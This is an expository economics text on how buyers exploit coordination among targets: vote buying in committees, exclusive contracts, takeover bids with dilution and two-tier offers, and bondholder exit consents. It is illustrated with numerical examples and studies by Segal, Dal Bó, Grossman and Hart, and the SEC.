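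Dal Bó concludes that members who merely promise one another to vote against a bad project will all support it when they vote. He includes the penny as a precaution, because he thinks that without it two of the three neighbours in his example might agree to vote no. Under his payoffs, that agreement would not hold, because either of the two would gain ε by switching to yes while the third votes yes. If all three agreed to vote no, nobody would gain by switching alone, but two of them could switch together and collect ε each. The penny may therefore be less necessary than Dal Bó supposed.

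### What talk does to exclusive contracts

Segal and Whinston applied the same test to exclusive dealing in their 2000 comment. If the incumbent must offer every customer the same terms, it cannot exclude the rival when customers can talk to each other. In the three-customer example, any two customers can bring in the rival by refusing together, and if the offer is below 12, neither would gain by signing while the other refuses. The incumbent cannot afford to offer all three customers 12 each.

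If the incumbent can offer different amounts to different customers, it can still keep the rival out, but not cheaply. Customers who are offered less than θ will refuse together if there are enough of them to bring in the rival. The incumbent must therefore pay θ to each of m customers, and it does so whenever Ng exceeds mθ. In the example, the incumbent pays 24 when customers can talk to each other, which is the most it might have had to pay if they couldn't.

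Other models produce similar offers without assuming that the targets communicate. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when the buyer can no longer choose the equilibrium it prefers, or can no longer offer different terms to different targets. The effects depend on whether a target becomes more or less eager to trade as others trade more. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* derives the best scheme for a buyer that is pessimistic about which equilibrium the targets will play. The buyer ranks the targets and pays the first enough to accept whatever the others do. It then pays the second enough to accept given that the first has, and so on. In the example with three customers, two of them again get 12 and the third gets nothing, although all three are identical. *Contracting for Coordination* surveys recent models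 of this kind and discusses their implications for discrimination and inequality between targets.

The table shows how far talk protects the committee of five.

| Offer | Price if members expect one another to accept | Price if they can also talk |
|---|---|---|
| The same flat payment to everyone | Almost nothing | 50 |
| Flat payments that may differ | Almost nothing | 30 |
| 0.01 for a yes vote, plus 10 if it is decisive | 0.05 | 0.05 |
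| One member at a time, paid on the spot, with V = 25 | Nothing | Nothing |

Small flat payments work only because each target expects the others to accept, so targets who can talk can defeat them by agreeing to refuse. Landeo and Spier found in the laboratory that talk weakened exclusive contracts. But talk doesn't help against payments for decisive votes, and it helps little when the buyer approaches members in turn. Two members might agree to refuse one after the other, but once the first has refused, the buyer offers the second her full 10, and she has no reason to keep her word.

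Louis-Sidois and Musolff calculated the price of flat offers to surplus members for the equilibrium in which the proposal is least likely to pass. Talk that only helps members choose among the equilibria analysed in the paper would therefore not raise that price. But if their losses are almost equal, the members could use talk to agree on who accepts and who refuses, and the buyer would have to pay more.

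Communication among targets may even help a buyer that makes unequal offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer found that an incumbent's strategy of paying some customers in full fails when offers are secret, because the incumbent is tempted to drop one of the payments. Dropping a payment would be harder if customers showed one another their offers.

### Binding pacts

Members who can make binding agreements with each other do much better. In Dal Bó's scheme, the three neighbours agree before the developer makes its offers that anyone who votes yes will pay t/2 to each neighbour who votes no. If everyone votes no, no money changes hands. Voting yes costs a neighbour t however the other two vote. If both of them vote no, she pays t. If one votes yes, she pays t/2 and gives up the t/2 she would have received by voting no. If both vote yes, she pays nothing but gives up t.

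The pact works like the personal cost η of voting yes, except that the members choose the size of the cost, t. The price for the three neighbours is the smaller of 3t and 2(θ + t), so they can raise it to the whole of V by choosing t.

In the committee of five, each yes voter would pay t/4 to each no voter. As long as t is below 30, the buyer does best to buy four votes, none of them decisive, for 4t. Setting t at 12.5 makes the price 50, which equals the members' combined loss and keeps out any buyer whose V is below 50. If the members know that V is 60, they can take all of it by setting t at 15. The buyer then pays 15 to each of the four yes voters, who each pass 3.75 to the fifth member. After losing 10 from the proposal, each of the four is 1.25 ahead and the fifth is 5 ahead. But if the members overestimate V and set t at 20, the price is 80 and the buyer leaves, although both sides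 could have gained from a deal.

Dal Bó notes that such a pact works only if its members have ample funds and enforcement is perfect. Legislators seldom pay one another for votes, but a political party can reward and punish its members. He suggests that politicians may want to develop parties partly because parties help them resist an outside buyer or choose their terms. Unions that discipline members who break ranks, purchasing groups that sign for all their customers, and cooperation agreements among creditors serve a similar purpose.

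These organisations also give the buyer a new person to bribe, the leader. If a party leader decides how all five members vote and loses only 10 herself, the buyer can deal with her alone. The price is then 10 again, unless the members can hold her responsible for their losses too.

### Customers who ally with the rival

Customers can also get help from the rival that the incumbent wants to keep out. In the three-customer example, suppose the rival would earn 5 from each free customer and must spend 8 to enter. If all three stay free, the rival makes a profit of 7, which it can offer to share equally among them. A customer who signs with the incumbent then gives up 14.33 instead of 12. Two signatures cost 28.67, and the incumbent can no longer afford them.

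A less profitable rival may not be able to offer enough. If it earned 3 from each customer and spent 5 to enter, it would have only 4 to share. The incumbent would have to pay 26.67 for two signatures, so it could still keep the rival out and make a small profit. Yet entry would have been worth 40 to the customers and the rival together and cost the incumbent only 27.

Innes and Sexton (1994), in *Strategic Buyers and Exclusionary Contracts*, study customers who can contract with the entrant or produce for themselves. They find that exclusive contracts are then generally efficient and keep out rivals whose entry would be wasteful. But when there are several unorganised customers, the incumbent divides and conquers, and sometimes keeps out an efficient rival too.

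Innes and Sexton propose banning price discrimination while leaving everyone free to sign exclusive contracts. This is consistent with Segal and Whinston's result on equal terms. But outside Innes and Sexton's setting, a ban might not be enough, because customers who expect one another to sign may still accept a token payment that is the same for all.

The incumbent may also act to stop its customers from organising. In *Customer Coalitions, Monopoly Price-Discrimination and Generic Entry Deterrence*, Innes and Sexton (1993) find that a monopolist will do this when consumers can form groups to bargain with it or produce for themselves.

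### A vote on changing the rule

A unanimity rule raises the price of buying the committee of five to 50, but it makes ordinary business harder to pass. Dal Bó asks whether members could protect themselves by switching to unanimity only when they need it. In his model, the buyer first announces its offers. The members then vote in secret on whether to require unanimity, and then in public on the proposal. The vote on the rule has to be secret because the buyer could otherwise rig it, just as it could rig the vote on the proposal.

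With this extra stage, the buyer can no longer win the vote for almost nothing. Suppose the buyer has promised a penny for each yes vote and a further 10 for a decisive one. Each member knows that she will lose 10 if the rule stays the same, whereas under unanimity the buyer would have to compensate everyone. She therefore gains by supporting the change if her vote on the rule is decisive, and loses nothing otherwise. All five vote for unanimity, and the proposal fails.

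The buyer can still win by giving some members a reason to keep the old rule. It cannot see how members vote on the rule, but it can promise a member an extra 10 if all five later vote yes on the proposal. All five will vote yes only if the change of rule fails, because under unanimity a member without such a promise would block the proposal. A member with the promise therefore votes against the change. If the change needs r votes, the buyer must make this promise to N − r + 1 members, which costs (N − r + 1)θ in total.

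| Votes needed to change the rule | Members the buyer must compensate | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 |

If changing the rule requires unanimity, the buyer has to compensate only one member, and the other four lose 10 each. If a simple majority can change the rule, the price is 30, the same as for a secret ballot on the proposal. In both cases the buyer cannot see individual votes and pays enough members to make them want the result it needs.

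The price reaches 50 only if any one member can demand unanimity. A buyer then succeeds only if V covers the members' total losses. Dal Bó points out that this rule in effect gives every member a veto. The veto does no harm in his model, where all members oppose the proposal, but in a real committee, someone who would lose 1 could block a proposal worth 10 to each of her four colleagues. Dal Bó expects the best threshold to lie between these extremes but does not work it out.

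Committees seldom change their voting rules openly, but Dal Bó thinks legislatures do so indirectly when they choose a bill's route. The Speaker of the US House can send a bill through two committees instead of one, which gives it another chance to fail. Dal Bó also cites Gordon Tullock's 1998 estimate that changing the status quo in Congress effectively takes a majority of about 60%, because Congress has two chambers and the president can veto bills.

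Requiring four votes out of five is enough to prevent free capture if one member never accepts a bribe and always votes no. The buyer then needs all four of the others and has to pay them 40.

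## When one target's acceptance helps or hurts the others

In the committee and in exclusive dealing, a target who accepts can only make things worse for the others. In some other deals, acceptance helps them. If one company buys up the factories in an industry and raises prices, the owners who refused to sell profit. Segal's general model from 1999 covers both cases. In that model, the direction of the effect determines whether the buyer gets too much agreement or too little.

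### What the buyer gains from a worse refusal

The buyer in Segal's model publicly commits to one offer for each target, and the targets answer at the same time. A target's payoff depends on her own answer, the others' answers and the money she receives. Segal assumes that the targets play whichever equilibrium the buyer likes best. The buyer then pays each of them just enough to match what she would get by refusing while the others accept, and keeps the rest:

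buyer's profit = total surplus − sum of the targets' refusal payoffs.

Total surplus is the combined gain of the buyer and the targets, so payments between them cancel out. If what targets get by refusing were fixed, the buyer would do best by maximising total surplus. But when acceptances hurt those who refuse, the buyer can make refusing worse by signing more targets, so it tends to sign too many. It tends to sign too few when acceptances help those who refuse.

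Suppose there are four targets, and each signature is worth 5 to the buyer and reduces the signer's payoff by 6. In one version, every signature also adds 2 to the payoff of each target who has not signed. In the other, it subtracts 2. In both, a signature does not affect the payoffs of other targets who have signed.

| Signatures | Worth to the buyer | Bill if signing helps refusers | Total surplus | Bill if signing hurts refusers | Total surplus |
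|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | −7 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 (8 each) | 6 | 8 (4 each) | −10 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 (10 each) | 3 | 6 (2 each) | −9 |
| 4 | 20 | 48 (12 each) | −4 | 0 | −4 |

If signing helps refusers, two signatures would be best for the group. They would bring the buyer only 10 and cost 16, because each signer could refuse and gain 2 from the other's signature. No number of signatures is profitable, so the buyer makes no deal. If signing hurts refusers, no signatures would be best for the group. But the buyer can get all four without paying, since a target who refused alone would lose 6 anyway. The buyer gains 20, which is the total surplus of −4 minus the four refusal payoffs, which add up to −24.

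Segal's theorem requires the surplus to depend only on the total amount of trade, however it is divided among the targets, and all trades to come in the same units. He gives an example with two unequal targets in which these conditions fail and the buyer trades too much even though trade helps non-signers. The theorem also allows for efficient outcomes. For instance, if everyone ought to sign, the buyer cannot get too many signatures. The surplus leaves out anyone who isn't a party to the deal, such as customers who pay more when one company owns all the factories.

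The inefficiency disappears if the buyer can make each deal depend on everyone's answers. Where signing hurts refusers, the buyer can ask each target to pay 6 for a promise that nobody will sign, and have those who agree commit to signing if anyone refuses. A target who refuses then loses 6 from the other three signatures, so she may as well pay. The buyer collects 24, 4 more than before, and nobody signs. Where signing helps refusers, the buyer can threaten to cancel everything if anyone refuses. It then pays two targets 6 each to sign, charges the other two 4 each, and keeps the whole surplus of 6. Segal considers such schemes unrealistic with many small targets, since a few lost replies can spoil them.

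### Signers, refusers and secret offers

When offers are public, the buyer considers any harm that one person's signing does to other signers, because it has to compensate them for it. Secret offers let it make further deals that hurt people who have already agreed.

Segal illustrates this with a manufacturer that supplies two competing shops. In a version with larger numbers than his, the retail price is 12 minus the total quantity sold, and production is free. The shops cannot get the goods elsewhere, so a shop that refuses earns nothing, whatever the other does. With public contracts, the manufacturer sells each shop 3 units for a total of 18. The retail price is then 6, and the manufacturer collects 36 from the two shops, which is the most that the three can earn together.

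If the contracts are secret, the manufacturer can sell the second shop 4.5 units for 20.25. The retail price falls to 4.50, and the first shop, which paid 18, takes in only 13.50. Shops that foresee this will not pay 18 for 3 units. In equilibrium, each buys 4 units for 16 and the manufacturer earns 32. It sells more than would maximize the three firms' joint profit, though shoppers pay less.

Secret offers can also bring the group closer to the best outcome. In the version where signing helps refusers, suppose each signature is worth 11 to the buyer instead of 5. Total surplus is highest with three signatures. Under public offers, the buyer stops at two, paying 8 for each and keeping 6. Under secret offers, the buyer would gain by adding a third signature for 10, because the first two signers would not see it and could not ask for more. The targets anticipate this, so three sign for 10 each.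 The buyer's profit falls to 3, but the total surplus rises from 18 to 21.

Segal generalises this comparison for identical targets. If signatures help both signers and refusers, or hurt both, secret offers lead to a less efficient outcome than public ones when the effect on signers is larger, and a more efficient outcome when the effect on refusers is larger. If the two effects are always equal, public and secret offers lead to the same result.

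These results assume that targets have passive beliefs about the offers they cannot see. Segal and Whinston (2003) drop this assumption in *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities*. They let the buyer offer menus of contracts and choose from them later, which limits the possible outcomes whatever the targets believe.

### When acceptances encourage one another

Whether accepting becomes more attractive as others accept depends on the difference between how their acceptance affects signers and how it affects refusers. In the four-target example, if signing hurts refusers, a target's cost of signing falls from 6 when nobody else signs to 0 when everyone else does. If the buyer offers everyone 1, all signing and all refusing are therefore both equilibria. If signing helps refusers, the cost rises from 6 to 12 as others sign. An offer of slightly more than 8 to all four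 then attracts exactly two of them, unless they randomise.

An acceptance that harms refusers can still discourage others from accepting if it harms signers more. If each signature reduced every refuser's payoff by 2 and every other signer's by 3, a target would lose 6 by signing rather than refusing when nobody else signed, and 9 when the other three did. Acceptances can also encourage one another without affecting refusers. A new technology may become more useful as more people adopt it, while those who keep the old one are unaffected.

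In his 2003 paper on coordination and discrimination, Segal considers two restrictions on the buyer. One stops it from choosing the equilibrium, and the other stops it from offering different terms to different targets. He finds that both reduce trade if targets become more eager to trade as others do, but have little or no effect if targets become less eager. Both typically make the outcome more efficient.

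In the example of the four targets who are hurt by refusing, a buyer that can choose the equilibrium gets all four signatures for nothing. If it cannot choose, it has to pay 12 in total, using offers that differ between targets. If it must also offer everyone the same terms, it needs to pay 6 each to be certain of success. That would cost 24 for signatures worth 20, so the buyer gives up, which is the best outcome for the group.

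### Divide and conquer as an ordered list

To get four signatures for 12, the buyer ranks the targets and pays each just enough to accept, given that those above her do.

| Place on the list | Payoff from refusing, if those above sign | Payoff from signing, before payment | Payment | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | −2 | −6 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | −4 | −6 | 2 | −4 |
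| Fourth | −6 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The targets still answer at the same time; the order only describes how they reason. Adding a penny to each payment would make them all strictly prefer to sign. The buyer earns 20, pays the targets 12 and keeps 8. The targets' costs total 24, so the payments cover half. Although the targets are identical, the first is fully compensated and the last gets nothing.

Unequal treatment is not always necessary. In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, Yuan (2025) studies bonuses for teams and finds a public scheme that gets full effort at the lowest possible cost without treating identical workers differently. Yuan says earlier schemes either did treat them differently or relied on private contracts and sometimes lotteries.

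### Whom to put first

When some targets have more at stake than others, the total the buyer pays depends on the order in which it signs them. Suppose four targets have stakes of 1, 2, 3 and 4. By signing, a target loses three times her stake if nobody else signs, twice her stake if one other does, her stake if two others do, and nothing if all three do. If the buyer starts with the smallest stake and works up, it pays 3 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 10, and the target with the largest stake gets nothing. In the reverse order it pays 12 + 6 + 2 + 0 = 20.

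Chan proves a general version of this rule. His proof requires a function, called a potential, that scores every combination of answers. Whenever one target changes her answer, her payoff must change by the change in the score times her own fixed weight. The buyer should rank the targets from lowest weight to highest. In the example, the weights are the stakes.

Chan applies the rule to employers who reward workers for not joining a union. An employer should start with workers who would gain little from the union or who earn low wages, regardless of how important they are to the union. A target's importance to others does affect the order in networks, where a person benefits from others only by joining. There, each target's weight is how much she values the network divided by how much she contributes to those she is linked to. Her number of links doesn't matter, because the benefits she brings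 her neighbours are offset by those she receives from them.

*Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) studies a buyer who negotiates in turn with two targets that differ in bargaining power. Total surplus is highest if the buyer starts with the stronger bargainer, whether the externalities are positive or negative.

### How pessimistic the buyer must be

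Earlier work mostly justified ordered offers by assuming that the buyer prepares for the worst equilibrium. Chan shows that such offers are also optimal for less pessimistic buyers, up to a limit set by the assumption that targets settle on the answers with the highest potential. With two players and two choices each, this assumption selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the one that is safer when each player is unsure what the other will do.

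If the four identical targets behaved this way, the buyer could offer each slightly more than 3 and all would sign. It would again pay about 12, so ordered offers cost no more than equal ones. But if the targets expected one another to refuse, they would turn down the equal offers, while ordered offers would still succeed. Under Chan's assumptions, no other offers do better than ordered ones when targets choose the outcome with the highest potential. A more pessimistic buyer expects no more from those other offers, and ordered offers work whatever it expects, so they are the best choice for that buyer too.

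A more optimistic buyer may do better with other offers. The most optimistic buyer expects all four targets to sign for nothing. Chan also constructs a game in which ordered offers are never the best choice if the rule for selecting equilibria is outside his range.

Besides the potential, Chan needs two conditions on how acceptances interact. First, for any two targets, one's acceptance must either always encourage the other to accept or always discourage it, whatever the rest do. Second, if A and B encourage each other, and B and C do too, then A and C must not discourage each other. The exclusive-dealing example with three customers meets these conditions. The committee of five does not, because a colleague's yes vote can make a member's own vote decisive or stop it from being decisive, depending on how the others vote.

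The table sorts the main cases by how one target's acceptance affects those who refuse. The last column shows which way public offers can go wrong for the parties to the deal. The entries mostly follow Segal's classification.

| Case | Effect on those who refuse | As others accept, accepting becomes | Possible error under public offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts that keep out a rival | Harmful | More attractive | Too much agreement |
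| Votes for a proposal that harms everyone | Harmful | More or less attractive, depending on the count | Too much |
| Takeover by a bidder who would run the firm worse | Harmful | More attractive | Too much |
| New technology, when the old one loses value with fewer users | Harmful | More attractive | Too much |
| New technology, when users of the old one are unaffected | None | More attractive | None |
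| Goods supplied to competing shops with no other source | None | Less attractive | None |
| Takeover by a bidder who would run the firm better | Helpful | Less attractive | Too little |
| Debt exchanged for shares in a struggling firm | Helpful | Less attractive | Too little |
| Factories sold to a company that is buying up the industry | Helpful | Less attractive | Too little |
| Land sold for a project, when the last owners can charge more | Helpful | Less attractive | Too little |

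## Takeover bids: free riding and pressure to sell

To take over a company, a bidder usually has to persuade the holders of a majority of its shares to sell. Each sale helps the remaining shareholders if the bidder would run the company better than its present managers, and hurts them if it would run the company worse. In both cases, a small shareholder can assume that her own shares will not decide the outcome, which makes it hard for a good bidder to buy cheaply and can make it easy for a bad one.

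### The good bidder's problem

Suppose a company has 1,000 shareholders with one share each. A share is worth 100 under the present managers and would be worth 140 under the bidder. The bidder offers 120 for each share, on condition that a majority sell.

| What happens, whatever she does | She sells | She keeps her share |
|---|---|---|
| The bid succeeds | 120 | 140 |
| The bid fails | 100 | 100 |

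A shareholder who ignores the small chance of being pivotal keeps her share. If everyone does this, the bid fails, although it would have made each of them at least 20 better off. The bidder can buy only by offering 140, but then it makes nothing on the shares and cannot recover the cost of bidding. Grossman and Hart (1980) used this argument in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* against the common belief that a badly run company with many small shareholders is vulnerable to a takeover. According to *Activism and Takeovers*, an investor who presses for improvements without buying the company has a similar problem, because the passive shareholders share the gains but not the cost.

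The price of a vote or a share depends on what its holder gets by refusing to sell. A shareholder who refuses gains 40, which makes these shares expensive, whereas the votes of the committee of five were cheap because refusing left a member with a loss of 10.

Grossman and Hart's remedy is to stop shareholders who refuse to sell from getting the whole gain. A company's charter can allow dilution, in which a new owner sells some of the company's assets to another firm it controls for less than they are worth. If dilution lowers each share's value by 30, a share the bidder has not bought is worth 110 after the takeover, so shareholders will sell for slightly more than 110. The bidder makes almost 30 a share and the shareholders gain a little over 10, which gives them a reason to put the clause in the charter before any bidder appears. Debt can have a similar effect. If the bidder buys a majority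 through a subsidiary that has borrowed against the company's assets, and then merges the two, the debt lowers the value of the shares the bidder did not buy.

### Can a bidder make shareholders pivotal?

Bagnoli and Lipman (1985), in *Successful Takeovers without Exclusion*, objected that in any company with a finite number of shareholders, some of them must be pivotal. Suppose there are five shareholders with one share each, and the bidder needs three shares. It offers 110 for any share. In one equilibrium, exactly three shareholders sell. If one of them refused, the bid would fail and she would be left with a share worth 100. The other two shareholders keep shares worth 140. The bidder makes 90 without any dilution.

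In this equilibrium, the five shareholders must somehow settle which three will sell, and everyone would rather be one of the two who don't. Bagnoli and Lipman also analyse the equilibrium in which all shareholders sell with the same probability. The bidder's best price is then about 119, at which each shareholder sells with probability 0.6 and the bid succeeds 68% of the time. A successful bid would raise the company's value by 200, and the bidder expects to make about 41 of that. This expected profit is proportional to the chance that exactly three shareholders sell. In a company with 1,001 shareholders, where the bidder needs 501 shares, the bidder expects only about 1.3% of the improvement by the same formula.

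Grossman and Hart had considered only bids whose outcome everyone could predict. In *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares*, the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk dropped this restriction and showed that an unconditional bid can sometimes succeed at a price below what the remaining shares will be worth.

The bidder does better if shareholders own several shares each and can sell some of them. Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992), in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus*, argue that the free-rider problem depends critically on the assumption that everyone owns a single share. Segal considers the extreme case. Suppose each shareholder has two shares, currently worth 100 each, and the bidder needs half of the total. It offers 60 per share. If everyone sells one share, each ends up with 60 in cash and a share worth 140, for a total of 200. Anyone who refused would stop the takeover and keep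 two shares worth 100 each, also a total of 200. Selling one share each is therefore an equilibrium, and the bidder gets the whole improvement.

Bagnoli and Lipman's simplest solution is a conditional bid. The bidder offers slightly more than 100 per share, but buys nothing unless all the shareholders sell all their shares. Anyone who refuses blocks the bid and is left with shares worth exactly 100 each, so they all sell and the bidder keeps almost the entire gain. Unanimity protected the committee, but here it helps the bidder, because no shareholder can refuse to sell and still benefit from the improvement.

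With many shareholders, a few lost replies are enough to spoil this. Suppose each of 1,000 shareholders has a 1% chance of not responding, perhaps because the letter gets lost. The chance that all respond is about 1 in 23,000. The bidder could require only 990 acceptances, but each shareholder would then have roughly a one in eight chance of being pivotal, and the bidder would have to offer about 131. The bid would still fail about 42% of the time, and the bidder could expect to make only about 5 a share. Requiring 980 acceptances would make success almost certain but raise the price to nearly 140.

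Segal proves that no bid, however sophisticated, can avoid this in the limit as the number of shareholders grows. Shareholders become non-pivotal even if each one's chance of failing to respond shrinks towards zero, provided that the expected number of missing replies keeps growing. For ordinary bids, the result holds without missing replies if the company's value rises smoothly with the bidder's stake. A bidder with 49% of the shares may then be able to make most of the improvements it could make with 51%, so no single share matters much.

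Kale and Noe (1997), in *Unconditional and Conditional Takeover Offers*, ran laboratory tests of the models with finite numbers of shareholders, varying the size of the group, the premium and whether the offer was conditional. For unconditional offers to groups of 28 to 40 people, the equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy predicted quite accurately how often they sold. Results for other designs were mixed. This supports the view that some people sell when their chance of being pivotal is small, but a listed company can have thousands of times as many shareholders. Noe and Gillette (2006), in *If at first you don't succeed*, consider a bidder that can make a new offer after a rejection. In theory, this option makes matters worse because it makes the first offer less credible.

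Given Segal's result, Grossman and Hart's argument holds up well for companies owned by many small investors, but it is weaker where a few people own large blocks of shares.

### The bad bidder's opportunity

Dilution can also help a bidder that would damage the company. Suppose the charter still allows the bidder to take 30 from each remaining share, but shares would be worth only 72 under its management. The bidder offers slightly more than 100 for 51% of the shares. For every 100 shares in the company, it loses about 1,428 on the 51 it buys and takes 1,470 from the other 49. Bagnoli and Lipman show that such a takeover can be an equilibrium. The bid must be for only part of the company, because a bidder that had to buy every share on offer would lose money.

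A two-tier bid does this openly by setting one price for the shares the bidder needs to gain control and a lower one for the rest. Suppose each share is worth 100 if the bid fails. The bidder offers 90 per share for 51% of the shares, on condition that it gets that many, and will later force the remaining shareholders to accept 60. If shareholders tender (offer for sale) more than 51%, the bidder buys the same fraction of each holder's tendered shares.

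| Other shareholders who tender | She keeps her shares | She tenders |
|---|---|---|
| Too few, even with her | 100 | 100 |
| Just enough if she joins them | 100 | 90 |
| Enough without her | 60 | 75 to 90 |

Only a pivotal shareholder has a reason to refuse. If shareholders expect the bid to succeed, they all tender, and each ends up with about 75 per share. Refusing together is also an equilibrium, and it would leave them all better off. Whether the bid succeeds therefore depends on what shareholders expect, as with the flat payment of 1 to each committee member.

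A higher first price can remove this dependence. Economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, gave an example in which shareholders expect a rival to offer $18 a share soon. The first bidder offers $20 for half of the shares and $10 for the rest, an average of $15. A shareholder tenders to avoid getting $10 if she expects the others to tender, and to get $20 if she expects them to hold out. She can count on the $20 only if the bidder will buy her shares even when few others tender.

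U.S. Steel made the best-known bid of this kind when it bought Marathon Oil in 1981 and 1982. It offered $125 a share in cash for 30 million shares, about 51% of the company, and planned to exchange each remaining share for a note with a face value of $100. Shareholders who waited stood to lose at least $25 a share. The structure was coercive, but the price was not low compared with Mobil's bid, which had started at $85, and Marathon's directors supported U.S. Steel's offer as an alternative to Mobil's.

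Bebchuk argued that even a bid for every share at a single price can put pressure on shareholders to sell. Those who expect unsold shares to be worth less than the bid after a takeover may sell even if they think the company is worth more independent. He proposed asking shareholders separately whether they want to sell if the takeover happens and whether they want it to happen. The bidder could take control only if a majority approved, and would have to pay those who voted no the same price as everyone else.

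In the example with prices of 90 and 60, a shareholder could then tender her shares and still vote no. Voting no saves her about 25 a share if her vote is decisive and costs her nothing otherwise. This works only if the bidder cannot reward shareholders for voting yes. Otherwise, it could offer to pay those whose yes votes are decisive.

### How shareholders fared

The SEC's *The Economics of Any-or-All, Partial, and Two-Tier Tender Offers* (1985) examined 228 cash bids from 1981 to 1984 in which the bidder bought at least some shares. The average premium over the earlier market price was 54.5% for two-tier bids, counting both tiers, and 59.6% for bids that offered to buy any or all of the shares. In two-thirds of the 38 two-tier bids, the prices of the two tiers differed by less than 20%, and in all but three the bidder eventually reached an agreement with the company's managers.

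In *Two-Tier Tender Offers*, a speech he gave as an SEC commissioner, Grundfest (1987) adds that even the second tier paid an average of 45% more than the price before the bid. In the four contests the study found between a two-tier bid and a more valuable cash bid for all the shares, the cash bid won three times. In the fourth, the managers had protected the two-tier bidder with an option.

These shareholders did better than those in the example, who end up with 75 for shares worth 100. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier market price may be lower than what they would have received from a later bidder. The companies that received two-tier bids were also much larger on average, and the sample leaves out bids that failed. Still, the evidence gives little sign that two-tier bids regularly forced shareholders to accept bad prices. Two of the SEC economists, Comment and Jarrell,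 returned to the subject in a 1987 journal article, *Two-tier and negotiated tender offers: The imprisonment of the free-riding shareholder*.

### What the law takes away

Some of the pressure to sell came from a deadline. Until December 1982, shareholders could have as little as 10 calendar days to claim a share of the higher price in a two-tier bid, while a bid for all shares had to stay open for 20 business days. The SEC then extended the claim period to cover the whole offer, and two-tier and partial bids became less common.

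Fair-price clauses in company charters require a bidder to pay shareholders bought out in the second tier a price comparable to the first. American rules have required equal prices within a single tender offer since 1986, but they don't cover the gap between tiers, because the second tier is normally a later merger. Under the mandatory bid rule in Britain and the European Union, a buyer that passes a set threshold (30% of the votes in Britain) generally has to offer to buy everyone else's shares at the highest price it has recently paid. A shareholder who waits can still sell at that price, so she doesn't need to tender out of fear. But she can also keep her shares, so a good bidder still faces free riding.

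A freezeout at the bid price would deal with both problems. It lets a bidder with a majority force the remaining shareholders to sell at the price it paid the others. In the first example, an unconditional bid of 101 succeeds because shareholders who wait get at most 101. A bid of 75 for shares worth 100 gives nobody a reason to tender. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan analyse a mechanism of this kind and describe it as closely related to American practice. The protection against bad bids is easily lost, since an extra penny for those who tender would make 75 acceptable to anyone who expected the bid to succeed. Gomes (1998) finds that freezeouts eliminate free riding, but that traders can force the bidder to pay more by buying blocks large enough to obstruct the freezeout.

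Other measures change who decides. An Indiana law that the US Supreme Court upheld in 1987 comes close to Bebchuk's vote, since someone who buys a large stake cannot use its votes unless a majority of the other shareholders agree. A poison pill gives the decision to the directors instead. It typically lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares very cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a certain size. This makes a takeover ruinous for the bidder unless the directors cancel the scheme, so the bidder must negotiate with them and cannot play the shareholders off against each other. Delaware's highest court allowed such a scheme in 1985, partly because of the threat of two-tier bids.

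Directors can also use the bidder's methods. In 1985 the oil company Unocal fought off a takeover by offering $72 a share for 30% of its own stock, and the remaining shares fell to $28. Grundfest found only eleven two-tier bids from outsiders in 1985 and 1986, and three of those were hostile throughout. He also listed nine cases from about the same period in which managers answered an equal cash offer to all shareholders with a two-tier deal of their own.

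## Debt exchanges that penalise creditors who refuse

A company that cannot pay its debts in full has much the same problem as a good bidder. It may be worth more if its creditors forgive part of the debt, but each creditor would rather the others did so. Gertner and Scharfstein (1991), in *A Theory of Workouts and the Effects of Reorganization Law*, modelled a struggling firm that owes money to a bank and to holders of publicly traded bonds. They found that poor coordination among the bondholders distorts the firm's investment, and that offering them cash or new securities for their bonds usually doesn't solve the problem.

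Suppose a company owes 100 to each of 100 bondholders. It would be worth 5,000 in bankruptcy, or 50 per bond. If it could eliminate the debt without going bankrupt, it would be worth 7,000. It offers each bondholder shares worth 60 in exchange for her bond.

| What happens, whatever she does | She accepts | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange succeeds | 60 | 100 |
| The exchange fails | 50 | 50 |

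The creditor holdout problem arises because the company could easily pay a single remaining bond in full. Bondholders therefore refuse the exchange, just as small shareholders refuse a good bid, and each ends up with 50 instead of 60.

### Voting on the way out

An exit consent lowers the payoff from refusing an exchange. Bondholders who accept must also vote to worsen the terms of the old bonds they are giving up. Since they will no longer hold those bonds, the worse terms hurt only the bondholders who refuse.

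In the example, suppose the vote would reduce the value of an old bond to 30. The table compares the original offer of 60 with an offer of 40.

| Other bondholders who accept | She refuses | She accepts 60 | She accepts 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough without her | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Just enough if she joins them | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Too few, even with her | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The exit consent solves the holdout problem for the good offer, since a bondholder can now only lose by refusing 60. But it also allows the bad offer to succeed, as in a two-tier takeover bid. Bondholders who expect the exchange to succeed will accept anything above 30, even though they would get 50 in bankruptcy.

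The company could instead promise everyone the same terms if enough bondholders accept, much like a freezeout at the bid price. Bondholders would then compare the offer with 50, so they would approve 60 and reject 40. An exit consent therefore isn't the only way to overcome holdouts, and it can also get bondholders to accept offers they ought to reject.

### How much a majority can take away

The leading American case on exit consents dates from 1986. Oak Industries, which made electronic components, had lost over $335 million in less than four years. Allied-Signal would invest $15 million in Oak only if holders of 85% of Oak's long-term debt accepted an exchange. Oak offered between $655 and $918 in cash for each $1,000 of debt, depending on the type of bond, apparently more than the market price. To accept, bondholders had to vote to delete the bonds' financial covenants, which are promises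 that restrict what a company may do while it owes the money.

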